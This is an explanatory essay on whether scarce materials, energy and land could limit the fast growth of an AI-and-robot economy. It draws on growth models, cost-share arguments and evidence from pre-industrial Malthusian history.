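# Do Resource Limits Cap Economic Growth? The Record So Far and the Case of an Automated Economy

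## What does it mean to say that resources have never capped growth?

Economists have disputed since the eighteenth century whether finite supplies of land, minerals and energy must eventually limit economic growth. The same question now arises for forecasts that AI and robots will do nearly all work and multiply the world's output, because production on that scale would use a great deal of metal and power. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) address it in a footnote to *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the organisation Forethought: "Historically, resource bottlenecks have never capped GDP growth". (GDP, gross domestic product, is roughly the value of everything an economy produces in a year.) They write that whenever a resource ran short, people used it more efficiently, switched to something else, or got better at mining it.

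The footnote is more hedged than that sentence suggests. Davidson and Hadshar call their view a guess and the subject an important one for further research. They see no reason for shortages to suddenly limit growth just as robots overtake human physical abilities, and they recall that similar predictions failed before, linking to peak oil and to *The Population Bomb*, the 1968 book that forecast mass famine. They also make an argument that does not depend on history. The human body consists mostly of carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and other common elements, so a machine as capable as a body need not contain anything rare, and in the long run energy would limit the number of robots before materials did. They grant that materials could still run short before then. For robots made of steel, copper and silicon, therefore, their case rests mainly on the historical claim.

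Davidson and Hadshar needed such a claim because their essay describes growth that feeds on itself. Once AI can direct machines as well as people direct their own hands, factories can make robots that build more factories and robots, and each addition speeds up the next. They estimate the pace from current manufacturing. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of plant and equipment they used. If all of that value took the form of new plant and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Subtracting the cost of human labour lengthens the estimate, and running the factories day and night shortens it. Better management by AI might cut it by a further factor of two to four, bringing the estimate to a year or less.

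Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on their other calculation, which starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 to make and does work worth $240,000 a year. Such a robot would pay for itself in five months. They raise this figure to between one and two years because new factories cost more than rented space in old ones, and building them quickly costs extra. They then lower it to about one year because AI would replace the human mental work included in a robot's price. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

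Both estimates assume that materials cost roughly what they do now. In the main text, Davidson and Hadshar hold the growth rate of robots constant for a given state of technology, "ignoring resource constraints for simplicity", and the footnote is attached to that phrase. If copper or electricity became more expensive as orders grew, a dollar of output would buy less new machinery and each doubling would take longer. Yearly doubling is in any case near the fast end of what they defend. Their appendix concludes with "a few years", and in the discussion below the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson pointed out that the estimates assume people reinvest everything the machines make. People now reinvest about a fifth of output, and at that rate the doublings would take five times as long.

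### Growth rates and levels

GDP is the market value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Economists correct it for inflation so that higher prices alone do not count as growth. "Final" means that statisticians count a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought to make it. They do count a new robot, because the factory that buys it keeps it. GDP measures value, so it can rise while the tonnage of metal in use stays the same, for instance when engineers design a better motor of the same weight.

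A count of robots therefore differs from GDP. Davidson and Hadshar note that robot doublings will not at first match the growth of industry as a whole, because there will be few robots compared with human workers. The difference slightly weakens the link between their evidence and their forecast, because the historical claim concerns the value of output, while the robots require a physical supply of material and power.

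The level of GDP is how much an economy produces, and its growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises from one year to the next. At a steady growth rate *g*, output doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, so growth of 2% a year doubles it in 35 years. GDP per person grew at roughly that rate over the twentieth century, according to one of the debaters in *The Great Inflection?*, an exchange about AI and growth in Asterisk. The same debater estimates that ten years of 20% growth would bring about 90 years of progress at the old rate. Output would grow about sixfold in that decade.

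An economy that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years, or about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). At 2% a year, the same increase would take about 350 years. Unless the faster economy learned to make much more from each tonne of material, its demand for materials would grow as much in a decade as it would over several centuries of ordinary growth.

### Three ways to run short

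Scarcity can affect the growth rate or the level of output, and "capped" can refer to either. Suppose three economies each have an output of 100 and grow at 4% a year. Every product in them contains a certain metal, which people recycle completely, and the rich ore runs out in the same year in all three.

In one economy, miners can turn to poorer ore and manufacturers can switch to other metals. Both take labour and machinery that would otherwise have gone into expansion, so growth falls to 3% and stays there. A scarcity like this, which slows growth somewhat without stopping it, is a *drag*.

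In another, plenty of ore remains but it lies deep. Nothing can replace the metal, manufacturers cannot make the same products with less of it, and miners can open new shafts only fast enough to add 2% a year to the amount in use. Output can then grow by at most 2% a year, whatever else people invest in. This is a *rate limit*, a scarcity that caps how fast output can grow but not how high it can eventually rise.

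In the last economy, too, nothing can replace the metal and nobody can produce the same output with less of it. The only ore left is a reserve that would support four times the present output. Output grows at 4% a year for about 35 years, until it reaches 400, and then stops growing for good. It has reached a *hard ceiling*, a level of output that an economy cannot exceed however much labour and capital it adds.

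The table compares the three economies with one that has no resource problem. The last column adds robots that arrive in the year the rich ore runs out and could double output every year if materials were plentiful. It assumes that the drag again reduces growth by a quarter, to 75% a year, and that robots can open the deep shafts no faster than people could.

| Economy | Growth after the rich ore runs out | Output after 35 years | Output after 100 years | Output after 10 years with robots |
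|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 4% | 395 | 5,050 | 102,400 |
| Drag | 3% | 281 | 1,920 | 26,900 |
| Rate limit | 2% at most | 200 | 720 | 122 |
| Hard ceiling | 4%, then none | 395 | 400 | 400 |

For the first 35 years, the economy under a hard ceiling grows exactly as fast as the one without a shortage, so it looks the healthiest of the three economies that have one. Its GDP figures show no sign that growth will stop. Over a century, it falls behind the other two economies with a shortage.

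With robots, the rate limit becomes a tighter constraint than the drag. Under a drag, output still grows about 270-fold in ten years, which is much less than a thousandfold but would still transform the world. Under a rate limit, output is only 22% higher after ten years, because the metal arrives no faster than before. Someone who believed in the robots would object that they could dig faster too, and much of the disagreement about an automated economy is over whether they could.

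### Which claim is true?

Taken literally, the claim that resources have never capped growth means that they have never set a maximum growth rate. In ordinary speech, it can also mean that they have never set a level at which growth stops. Readers may easily conclude, too, that resources have never much slowed growth. The evidence for these three claims differs a great deal.

The claim that resources have never capped growth is true if a cap means a hard ceiling. World output is still growing, so no shortage has yet set a level that it could not pass. Warnings of a ceiling also tend to be conditional. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a sceptical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, raises the concern that the resources people now rely on are too scarce to support a thirtyfold rise in GDP. Such a rise is about five doublings, which would take some 170 years at 2% annual growth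 and five years in an economy that doubled annually. But the limit applies only to the present mix of resources. If people can change the mix, it is not a hard ceiling on GDP, and what matters is how fast they can change it and at what cost.

The claim is doubtful if it means that resource limits have never slowed growth. The efficiency, substitution and better mining that the footnote cites all take work. If rich ore had lasted, the engineers who extract metal from poorer ore would have done other work, and some of that work would have added to growth. Davidson does not deny this, and he wrote in the forum discussion that his view is compatible with a much larger supply of raw materials boosting output. So both sides accept that there has been some drag, and the open question is how large it has been.

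The claim that resources have never capped growth is also doubtful if a cap means a limit on the rate of growth, chiefly because of land. Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology and growth, describes land as a relatively fixed resource that constrained growth until about the time of the Industrial Revolution. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) points out that world population still rose more or less continuously from the beginning of farming. Because the scarcity of land held growth back for thousands of years without stopping it, it looks much more like a rate limit than a hard ceiling.

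The forecast of an automated economy depends on which of these limits applies. It is compatible with a hard ceiling if the ceiling is far away, and Davidson and Hadshar expect one. They write in footnotes that access to matter and energy will eventually constrain the number of robots, at least until expansion beyond Earth, and that a planet producing much more energy than it receives from the sun would become too hot to live on. They estimate that world energy use could grow to 1,000 to 10,000 times its present level. The forecast is also compatible with a moderate drag, as the table shows, but not with a rate limit of a few per cent a year, even with unlimited ore in the ground.

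The rate limit is therefore the reading that matters most for their argument, and the absence of a hard ceiling in the past does little to rule out a rate limit. One critic in the forum discussion argued that robot factories need raw materials and energy, and that although miners could work deposits that are uneconomic today, opening them takes far longer than the doubling times in the essay. The objection was only about pace, which can limit an economy of any size. The critic did not predict that the ore would run out or that new mining technology would fail.

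Another commenter disputed the historical claim, arguing that humanity spent most of its history at a Malthusian limit, with population limited by the food the land could supply, and that unlimited good land would have allowed much faster growth. If Davidson and Hadshar meant only that resources had never put a hard cap on GDP, the commenter accepted that, but it seemed "kind of like a fully general argument", one that would work equally well for any limit, since nothing has put a hard cap on an output that is still growing.

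Davidson replied that he had meant something stronger than the absence of a hard cap. Over the past few hundred years, he said, societies spent only a minority of GDP on obtaining new raw materials, which he took as a sign that access to materials had not been a significant bottleneck.

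## How can a drag on growth be told from a ceiling?

Davidson's inference from low spending on raw materials rests on the argument that if a resource put a hard cap on GDP, people would in theory use all of GDP to relieve the shortage, because nothing else could raise output. He proposed measuring a bottleneck by the percentage GDP would rise with a little more of the resource. He suggested, as a question, that the share of GDP spent on the resource would be proportional to that gain.

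The argument is correct for an economy that has reached its ceiling. Whether a small share also rules out a future ceiling depends on how well other inputs can replace the resource.

### Production with a fixed resource

A production function, *Y* = *F*(*X*, *R*), gives the output *Y* that an economy can make in a year from an amount *R* of some resource and an amount *X* of everything else, such as labour, machinery and buildings. Robots are part of *X* and are an *accumulable factor*, an input whose supply grows when people invest output in it. Here *R* is assumed to be a *fixed factor*, one whose supply investment cannot raise, and units are chosen so that *X*, *R* and *Y* all equal 1 today.

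Fixed proportions are the strictest case. Each unit of output needs a set amount of both inputs, as a bicycle needs a frame and two wheels, and a surplus of one is useless without the other. If there is enough of the resource for twenty times today's output, then

*Y* = the smaller of *X* and 20*R*.

Output rises in step with *X* until it reaches 20, and after that more machinery adds nothing, as in the earlier example of the hard-ceiling economy.

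In the Cobb-Douglas function, more of one input can always make up for less of the other:

*Y* = *X*^0.95 × *R*^0.05.

A 1% increase in *X* raises output by about 0.95%, however large *X* already is. With *R* fixed at 1, ten times as much *X* gives 8.9 times the output, and a hundred times as much gives 79 times. The fixed resource is therefore a drag on growth but never a ceiling, even though output would be zero without it.

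These two functions differ in their *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how readily one input replaces another when prices change. If the resource becomes 1% more expensive relative to other inputs, producers cut the amount they use, relative to those inputs, by σ%. The elasticity is zero under fixed proportions and one in the Cobb-Douglas function. The constant-elasticity function, or CES, allows any other value:

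*Y* = (0.95*X*^ρ + 0.05*R*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

For an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function simplifies to

*Y* = 1 / (0.95/*X* + 0.05/*R*).

As *X* grows, 0.95/*X* approaches zero, so with *R* at 1, output rises towards 1/0.05, or 20, but never passes it. Any elasticity below one produces such a ceiling. With an elasticity above one, the economy could keep producing without the resource.

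### What a cost share measures

Nobody can observe a production function directly, but statisticians can add up what people spend on a resource. In a competitive market, producers keep buying a resource until the last tonne adds as much to output as it costs. If they spend 5% of total income on it, its cost share is 0.05. An extra 1% of the resource then costs 0.05% of income, so it must add about 0.05% to output. The cost share therefore equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of the resource, which is the quantity Davidson wanted to measure.

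The result holds far beyond a simple economy with two inputs. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, start from a theorem that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small percentage gain in one industry's productivity raises total output by that percentage times the ratio of the industry's sales to GDP. This is true however complicated the supply chains are and whatever the elasticities.

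At a hard ceiling, 1% more of the resource allows 1% more output, and 1% more of everything else allows none. The resource's cost share must then be 100%. Trammell and Korinek report the same result for a fixed factor that other inputs replace poorly in their review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). As machinery accumulates, the factor's share of income rises towards 100%. If no more of the resource could be found, that income would go to its owners as rent, because exploration would achieve nothing.

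So Davidson is right that a small cost share shows the resource is not holding back output much at present. In the economy with an elasticity of 0.5 and a cost share of 5%, an unlimited free supply of the resource would raise today's output by only about 5%. The extra material is less useful because it substitutes poorly for machinery, and there is not enough machinery to go with it. But the same poor substitution makes the resource a severe constraint once machinery becomes plentiful.

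### From a 5% share to a ceiling

The table shows five economies that all start with a resource share of 5%. In each, *R* stays at 1 while *X* grows tenfold and then a hundredfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output at *X* = 10 | Resource share at *X* = 10 | Output at *X* = 100 | Resource share at *X* = 100 | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.3 | 1.6% | 91 | 0.5% | none |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.9 | 5% | 79 | 5% | none |
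| 0.8 | 8.6 | 9% | 66 | 14% | 160,000 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 34% | 16.8 | 84% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 99.8% | 2.1 | almost 100% | 2.1 |

An economist who knew only today's share could not tell these economies apart, even though one is about to stop growing, another can grow 160,000-fold, and two have no ceiling. When the elasticity, σ, is below one, the ceiling is (1/share)^(σ/(1 − σ)) times today's output, so a modest error in the elasticity can change the ceiling by orders of magnitude.

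A forecaster who assumes that the share will stay at 5% in effect assumes a Cobb-Douglas economy. If *X* increases a hundredfold, that assumption predicts 79 times today's output. If the elasticity is really 0.5, the forecast is nearly five times the correct figure. Baqaee and Farhi point out that Hulten's theorem is only a first-order approximation, exact for tiny changes but less accurate as changes get larger. They describe the Cobb-Douglas economy as a very special case because its shares never move, which makes the approximation exact for changes of any size.

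Electricity production and the retailer Walmart each have sales of about 4% of US GDP, so under Hulten's theorem a small disruption to either would have about the same effect on GDP. A large disruption to electricity would do far more damage than one to Walmart, because shoppers can go to other shops but few industries can run without power.

*How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee 2025) reports that oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, as embargoes and the Iranian Revolution cut supply. A further cut of the same size would therefore have been about four times as harmful in 1980 as in 1972. When Baqaee and Farhi allowed for the change in oil's share, their estimate of the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s rose from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output, which is still small. The episode supports the claim that a resource's share of GDP can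 change quickly when the resource becomes scarce, but people had little time to adapt to the sudden cut in supply, so it does not measure how far they can substitute over decades.

Changes in the resource's share are more informative than its size. With an elasticity of 0.5, the first doubling of *X* raises the share from 5% to 9.5%, which statisticians would notice. Under fixed proportions there might be no warning, because the resource would be in surplus, and therefore cheap, until the year it ran short. The usefulness of a warning also depends on the speed of growth. The first doubling of *X* would take 35 years at 2% annual growth, but one year in a robot economy that doubled annually.

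Trammell and Korinek choose the Cobb-Douglas function as their main case for natural resources. They observe that less than 5% of income goes to resources, with no appreciable upward trend, and they consider a hard constraint unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly for physical reasons. Under Cobb-Douglas, resources would slow an automated economy, but it would still grow very fast. If technical progress by itself raised output by 1% a year, growth would be about 1.5% a year with today's machinery and 20% a year once machines did all the work.

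Without technical progress, even their economy would eventually stop growing, because each extra machine would add slightly less output than the one before, while wear and tear would rise in proportion to the number of machines. But if the economy at first built twice as much machinery as wore out, and kept investing the same fraction of output, its stock of machinery would grow about a millionfold before replacements absorbed all investment. With an elasticity of 0.5, the stock would grow only 21-fold and output would settle at 10.5, about half the theoretical ceiling. The forecast therefore depends more on the choice of function than on the 5% share, which is the same in both economies at the start.

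### Weak links

The same mathematics applies when the scarce input is a kind of work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one, and call the slowest tasks weak links. If an economy could perform every task but one in infinite amounts, its total output would be no larger than its output of the remaining task.

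Jones and Tonetti use this model to explain why automation might raise growth only gradually. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, their simulated growth rate reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last human tasks. Income can become infinite because the model includes capital and labour but no natural resources. If production also needed copper and electricity, either might become the weak link once labour no longer was.

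There is evidence that weak links have already slowed growth. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that industries with slow productivity growth took up a rising share of the American economy between 1948 and 2014, and that this lowered total productivity growth over the period by 20 percentage points, or about 0.3 points a year. Growth continued, as it can when the slow industries keep improving.

Jones and Tonetti's history also gives some reason to doubt resource ceilings. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had used machines only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950. Most of the growth came from moving more tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour differs from the elasticity between tasks when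 firms can change which tasks they automate. A resource might likewise be hard to replace while producers keep their present methods and much easier to replace once they adopt new ones.

Joseph Stiglitz made a similar point about resources in his chapter of Smith's collection *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979). He argued that whether an economy can do without a resource depends on the elasticity of substitution as use of the resource approaches zero, which could be higher or lower than it is today. Producers may find it easy to cut the first tenth of their use of a metal and impossible to cut the last, or they may struggle at first and then switch to a technology that needs none. Even if manufacturers could not reduce the metal in any product, consumers could switch to products that contain less of it.

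### Raising the ceiling

The ceiling of 20 in the example exists because *R* stays at 1. If *R* doubled, the ceiling would rise to 40. People can raise *R* by spending output on mining, recycling or power stations. They can also use each tonne more efficiently, which economists call resource-augmenting technical progress. A design that halves the copper in every motor has the same effect as doubling the copper supply.

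Davidson accepted in the forum discussion that raw materials are probably a stronger bottleneck than a Cobb-Douglas function implies, with ρ below zero and so an elasticity of substitution below one. But he expected that people would be able to spend output to get more raw materials, since an economy growing faster because it had more labour and capital could use both to gather them.

Suppose instead that people can always obtain another unit of *R* by diverting a fixed amount of *X* to mining, and that mining takes 5% of *X* today. *R* can then grow in step with *X*, so the ceiling disappears, even with an elasticity of 0.5. If poorer ores mean that each unit of *R* requires ten times as much *X*, mining takes 14% of *X*, and the economy produces 19% less from the same total inputs. If each unit requires a hundred times as much, mining takes 34% and output is 52% lower. An economy that would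 otherwise have doubled every year by reinvesting everything would grow by 81% a year in the first case and 48% in the second. These losses are large, but growth continues, so even the hundredfold increase is a drag rather than a ceiling.

The calculation assumes that mines open as quickly as machines arrive to work them. If they cannot, spending more will not help in time. Suppose that new supply and better efficiency together raise the effective amount of *R* by only 3% a year, while *X* doubles annually. The ceiling stays at 20 times the effective supply, so it also rises by 3% a year. Output would grow 26-fold in the first decade, but growth in the tenth year would be only about 5% and still falling towards 3%, because a slowly rising ceiling eventually limits how fast output can grow.

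Davidson's case therefore depends on how fast supply can respond, and past spending on materials is weak evidence of that. Mining costs in a robot economy and the time needed to open mines and build power stations would be much more direct evidence.

### Resources that run out

A field or a river can supply about the same amount every year, but oil is a finite stock, so its use must eventually decline towards zero. In the 1970s, economists asked whether an economy that needed such a resource could keep consumption per person from ever falling, a more modest goal than growth. In his lecture notes chapter *Natural resources and economic growth*, Groth (2015) describes their work as a response to *The Limits to Growth*, the pessimistic 1972 book by Donella Meadows and colleagues. Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, identified three forces that could offset a shrinking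 supply: technical change, the replacement of resources by capital, and returns to scale, meaning that a larger economy may produce more from each unit of input.

People can replace the resource completely if the elasticity of substitution between it and capital is above one, so its exhaustion need not matter. If the elasticity is below one and technology stands still, consumption must eventually collapse. With an elasticity of 0.5 and an initial resource share of 5%, output per unit of the resource can never exceed twenty times its present level. A stock equal to 50 years of current use could support current output for at most 1,000 years, however much machinery people built. Groth adds that returns to scale would help but could not prevent the collapse on their own.

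The Cobb-Douglas case attracted most attention because it lies on the boundary. Production always needs some of the resource, yet the amount needed per unit of output can shrink without limit. Robert Solow contributed to this debate with *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* (1973), a working paper that he published the following year. According to Groth, Solow found that with a constant population, capital that never wears out and no technical progress, people can sustain constant consumption for ever if, and only if, capital's cost share exceeds the resource's.

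The reason is that resource use must fall fast enough for its total over all future years to be finite. Suppose capital's share is 30% and the resource's is 5%. Each doubling of capital then lets producers make the same output with 1/64 of the resource. If people add a constant amount to the capital stock every year, total resource use never exceeds a fixed sum. With equal shares, doubling capital would only halve resource use. Annual use would eventually shrink roughly as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series grows without limit, so any finite stock would run out.

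Investment need not be high. Solow observed that in a competitive economy, investing exactly the income from the resource gives the highest sustainable consumption. John Hartwick generalised this result in 1977, and it is now called Hartwick's rule. In the example, people would invest 5% of output each year. If the capital stock were initially worth three years of output, a reserve equal to 12 years of initial use would last for ever. After 60 years, capital would have doubled and annual resource use would have fallen to 1/64 of its initial level.

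Results like that made critics distrust the production function itself. *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production* (Couix 2019) traces the dispute that Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly had with Solow and Stiglitz from the early 1970s to the end of the 1990s. Georgescu-Roegen and Daly held that physical laws make natural resources essential and that economists must substantially change their models to reflect this. Groth accepts part of the criticism. He writes that a resource cannot serve its purpose below some minimum quantity, so in the very long run an economy must do without exhaustible resources entirely. A Cobb-Douglas function may still be a reasonable guide for a tenfold fall in resource use but useless for a millionfold fall.

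Technical progress makes the conditions easier to meet. For a Cobb-Douglas economy growing at a steady rate, Groth derives

*g* = (*a* − *s*(*n* + *u*)) / (1 − *k*).

Here *g* is growth in output per person, *a* is the rate of technical progress, *n* is population growth, and *u* is the fraction of the remaining stock that people use each year. The cost shares of the resource and capital are *s* and *k*. If a constant population uses 2% of the remaining stock each year, with *s* at 5% and *k* at 30%, depletion lowers annual growth by about 0.14 percentage points, which economists might struggle to detect.

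If machines replaced all labour, *k* would rise to 95%, and the same depletion would lower growth by 2 percentage points. The drag would be fourteen times as large because each loss of output also reduces investment in the machines that would have produced more output. The drag would still be small compared with the gain from automation, since technical progress of 1% a year would produce growth of 18% with depletion, instead of 20% without it. But it could be quite visible in an automated economy even if it is too small to notice in historical data.

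With an elasticity below one, progress has to increase the output from each unit of the resource. Groth cites a calculation by Partha Dasgupta that generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity took nearly seven pounds of coal in 1900 and less than one by the 1960s, an improvement of about 3% a year. If efficiency kept rising at that rate, people could reduce their use of the resource by 3% a year and maintain output indefinitely from a stock equal to 33 years of current use. Doubling output every year would be much harder, because the efficiency of resource use would also have to double annually unless people could find more of the resource.

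In 1974, Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal considered a more abrupt escape. In their model, as Groth describes it, people might discover a *backstop technology*, such as a lasting source of energy, that makes the exhaustible resource unnecessary. Nobody knows when the discovery will come, so the problem is to make the existing stock last until then.

### What a flat share can hide

In the Smith volume, Stiglitz considered the history of resources' share of income as a possible test. He reasoned that if elasticities were far below one, resources that had become scarcer should have taken rapidly rising shares of income. He saw no such dramatic shifts for resources as a whole over the previous hundred years.

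But a flat share has two possible explanations. Substitution may be easy, or it may be hard but miners and engineers have kept the effective supply growing as fast as demand. Groth points out that if the elasticity of substitution is below one, the absence of a rising share implies considerable resource-augmenting progress. Both explanations fit the data. If substitution is easy, an automated economy could grow fast even if the supply of materials grew slowly. But if past growth depended on improving supply and efficiency, an economy that grew thirty times as fast would need those improvements to come about thirty times as fast too.

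A resource's share of output can stay constant even while incomes fall. In *Sustainable Growth and Secular Trends*, Peretto and Valente (2024) model an economy that starts with an exhaustible resource and a growing population, and may later begin to innovate. Some versions of this economy reach lasting growth. Others never industrialise, or industrialise and then see a permanent decline in income per person. The resource's share of output is the same in all of them because Peretto and Valente assume a Cobb-Douglas function for final goods. The resource's price can also fall for a long time after extraction has peaked, as miners become more efficient, so a falling price does not guarantee that the resource is plentiful.

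Stiglitz doubted that statistical tests would resolve the disagreement, because he suspected that the margins of error were wide enough for optimists and pessimists to go on arguing. He thought land was the only resource whose share of income had changed markedly over several centuries. It had once received as much as half of all income, but by the 1970s it received much less, even though there were far more people per acre.

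## How did a fixed supply of land govern growth before 1800?

Landowners could take half of all income because almost everything people used, including food, animal feed, wool, timber and fuel, came from fields, pastures and woods. Farmers could add farmland by clearing forests and draining marshes, but not as fast as the population could grow. The English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus based *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) on this difference. He argued that when people became better off, they married earlier and lost fewer children to hunger and disease, so the population grew until each person had no more than before. Economists call an economy *Malthusian* if its population rises in this way until income per person falls back to subsistence.

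### The Malthusian model

In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), Ashraf and Galor set out a simple version of the model. Adults spend a fixed fraction of their income on raising children, and each surviving child costs the same amount, so richer adults raise more children. Population is steady only when adults earn just enough to raise one child each. If a child costs five sacks of grain and adults spend a quarter of their income on children, population is steady at an income of 20 sacks per adult. Better ploughs don't change the cost of a child or the fraction of income spent on children, so they cannot change income in the long run.

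The Cobb-Douglas function can describe production, with land as the fixed factor:

*Y* = *A* × *Z*^a × *L*^(1−a).

Here *Z* is the amount of land, *L* is the number of people who work it, *A* is the level of technology and *a* is land's cost share. Dividing by *L* gives output per person:

*Y*/*L* = *A* × (*Z*/*L*)^a.

Income per person rises with better technology and falls as more people share the land. Suppose land's share is 30% and a new crop rotation raises *A* by 10%. Income per person rises at once from 20 sacks to 22, and more children survive. Each 1% rise in population then lowers income per person by about 0.3%, so it returns to 20 sacks once the population has grown by 37%. Total output is then also 37% higher, but people are no richer on average than before the new rotation.

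If technology keeps improving, population grows just fast enough to cancel the gains. With technical progress of *p* a year, income stays constant when *a* times population growth equals *p*, so population grows at the rate

*n* = *p* / *a*.

If technology improves by 0.03% a year and land's share is 30%, population and total output both grow by 0.1% a year and double in about 700 years. The same formula, with machines in place of people, gives the 20% growth of the automated economy described earlier.

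If technology stands still, fixed land sets a ceiling on population at the number that existing methods can feed. Every improvement in those methods raises the ceiling, so over the long run fixed land limits the rate of growth rather than setting a hard ceiling.

In the model, doubling the land eventually doubles population and output, even if nobody invents anything. Settlers in British North America came close to this because they could keep taking land from Native Americans. Malthus reported that their numbers doubled in about 25 years, a growth rate of 2.8% a year. At that rate a population grows 16-fold in a century, whereas at 0.1% a year it grows by about a tenth.

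The comparison supports the forum commenter who told Davidson that unlimited good land would have allowed much faster growth. But fixed land kept growth so low only because technology improved slowly. If technology had improved by 1% a year, the same land could have supported population growth of 3.3% a year, which is faster than the settlers multiplied, so incomes would have risen.

### Evidence from population and wages

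If the model is right, places with better technology or better soil should once have had more people per square kilometre, but not richer people. Ashraf and Galor tested this with estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. As a stand-in for technology, they used the time since people in each country had taken up farming, because a dense population might itself produce more inventions. The descendants of early farmers tended to have more advanced writing and transport in the year 1000.

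Ashraf and Galor compared 31 countries for which they had income estimates for 1500. A 1% longer history of farming was associated with 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income per person. Land that was 1% more productive was associated with 0.58% higher density and 0.04% higher income per person. Neither income difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Some hidden advantage might have led people both to farm early and to live more densely. To guard against this, Ashraf and Galor used only the differences in timing that came from the number of local wild plants and animals suitable for domestication. This raised the estimated effect of early farming on density from 1.39% to 2.08% in a sample of 96 countries.

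The income result is less secure than the density result. With only 31 countries, the margin of error includes an income effect of about 0.4%. The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and the test would be circular if he had filled gaps in the records by assuming people lived near subsistence. Maddison denied doing so, and the results for 1500 changed little when Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with more income data.

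In England, plague reduced the number of people without changing the amount of land. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, compared population with the real wages of unskilled builders from 1250 onwards. Repeated plagues, including the Black Death of 1348, halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If technology had improved in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more, so Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600.

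They calculate from the change between the 1340s and the 1360s that a 1% fall in the workforce raised wages by about 0.7%. If the elasticity of substitution between land and labour was 0.66, as other research suggests, land's share of income was about 46%, close to the half that Stiglitz mentioned. In a fuller model that includes capital, they estimate that 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54%. Land was therefore a severe bottleneck by Davidson's own measure. Today, 1% more natural resources would raise output by less than 0.05%, if their share of income is a guide.

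Population also grows more slowly when land plays a larger role in production. If *a* is 0.54 instead of 0.3, technical progress of 0.03% a year supports population growth of less than 0.06% a year, and the population takes more than 1,200 years to double.

Population in England responded very slowly to income, which is one departure from the simple model. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only about three to six percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population would have taken 115 years to recover half its losses if the number of days people worked varied as some historians believe, and 356 years if it stayed constant. With constant working days, the estimated response is so weak that its margin of error includes zero.

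Incomes could therefore stay well above subsistence for centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity growth of 3% per decade would eventually have doubled wages even in the pre-industrial economy. This could explain long periods of prosperity such as those in ancient Rome and Song China. Because land restrained growth gradually, through crowding, the formula for *n* describes growth over a thousand years better than growth over a single century.

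Historians disagree about whether there was any progress before 1600. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that British GDP per person grew slowly but steadily from 1270, but Gregory Clark's figures imply that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. World population appears to have grown by about 0.6% per decade between 1200 and 1500, which would require productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade. Productivity growth that slow is within the margin of error of the estimates for England.

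### Land or catastrophe?

For most of human history people lived by hunting and gathering, and it is less certain that land limited their numbers. Anthropologists who studied foragers in the twentieth century mostly found populations growing by 1% to 3% a year. At those rates, 100 people would have billions of descendants in less than 2,000 years. Archaeologists estimate earlier populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, and they find average growth of only about 0.04% a year over thousands of years in Australia, Wyoming and Colorado. Anthropologists call this mismatch the forager population paradox.

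One explanation is that disasters repeatedly killed the people added in good years. *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox* examines births and deaths in ten small-scale human societies and five groups of wild chimpanzees. In most of the human societies, it would have taken an unprecedented change in average fertility or survival alone to stop population growth. But Michael Gurven, an anthropologist who worked on the study, says in UC Santa Barbara's *The Population Paradox* that catastrophes alone are not enough either. The best explanation he and his colleagues found combined somewhat lower fertility, somewhat higher mortality and occasional catastrophes. If war and epidemics did much to limit population, extra land would have sped up population growth less than the Malthusian model implies.

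Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, agree that hunter-gatherer populations rose and crashed, but argue that the productivity of the environment ultimately limited them. Tax records of the Sámi, who hunted in what is now northern Norway and Finland, show populations growing by 1% to 3% a year in good periods of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and then collapsing. War caused one collapse, between 1577 and 1590. But Sámi communities complained of scarce game and hunger during the declines of the 1610s and of 1645 to 1655. The later decline followed rapid growth, so the hunters may have outgrown what the region could support.

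Tallavaara and Jørgensen then simulated a population that repeatedly boomed and crashed, and drew artificial radiocarbon dates from it. The dates showed the long-run average but not the booms. The modern growth rates may therefore show how fast foragers multiply when they have room, while the archaeological rates may show how fast the environment's capacity to feed them changed.

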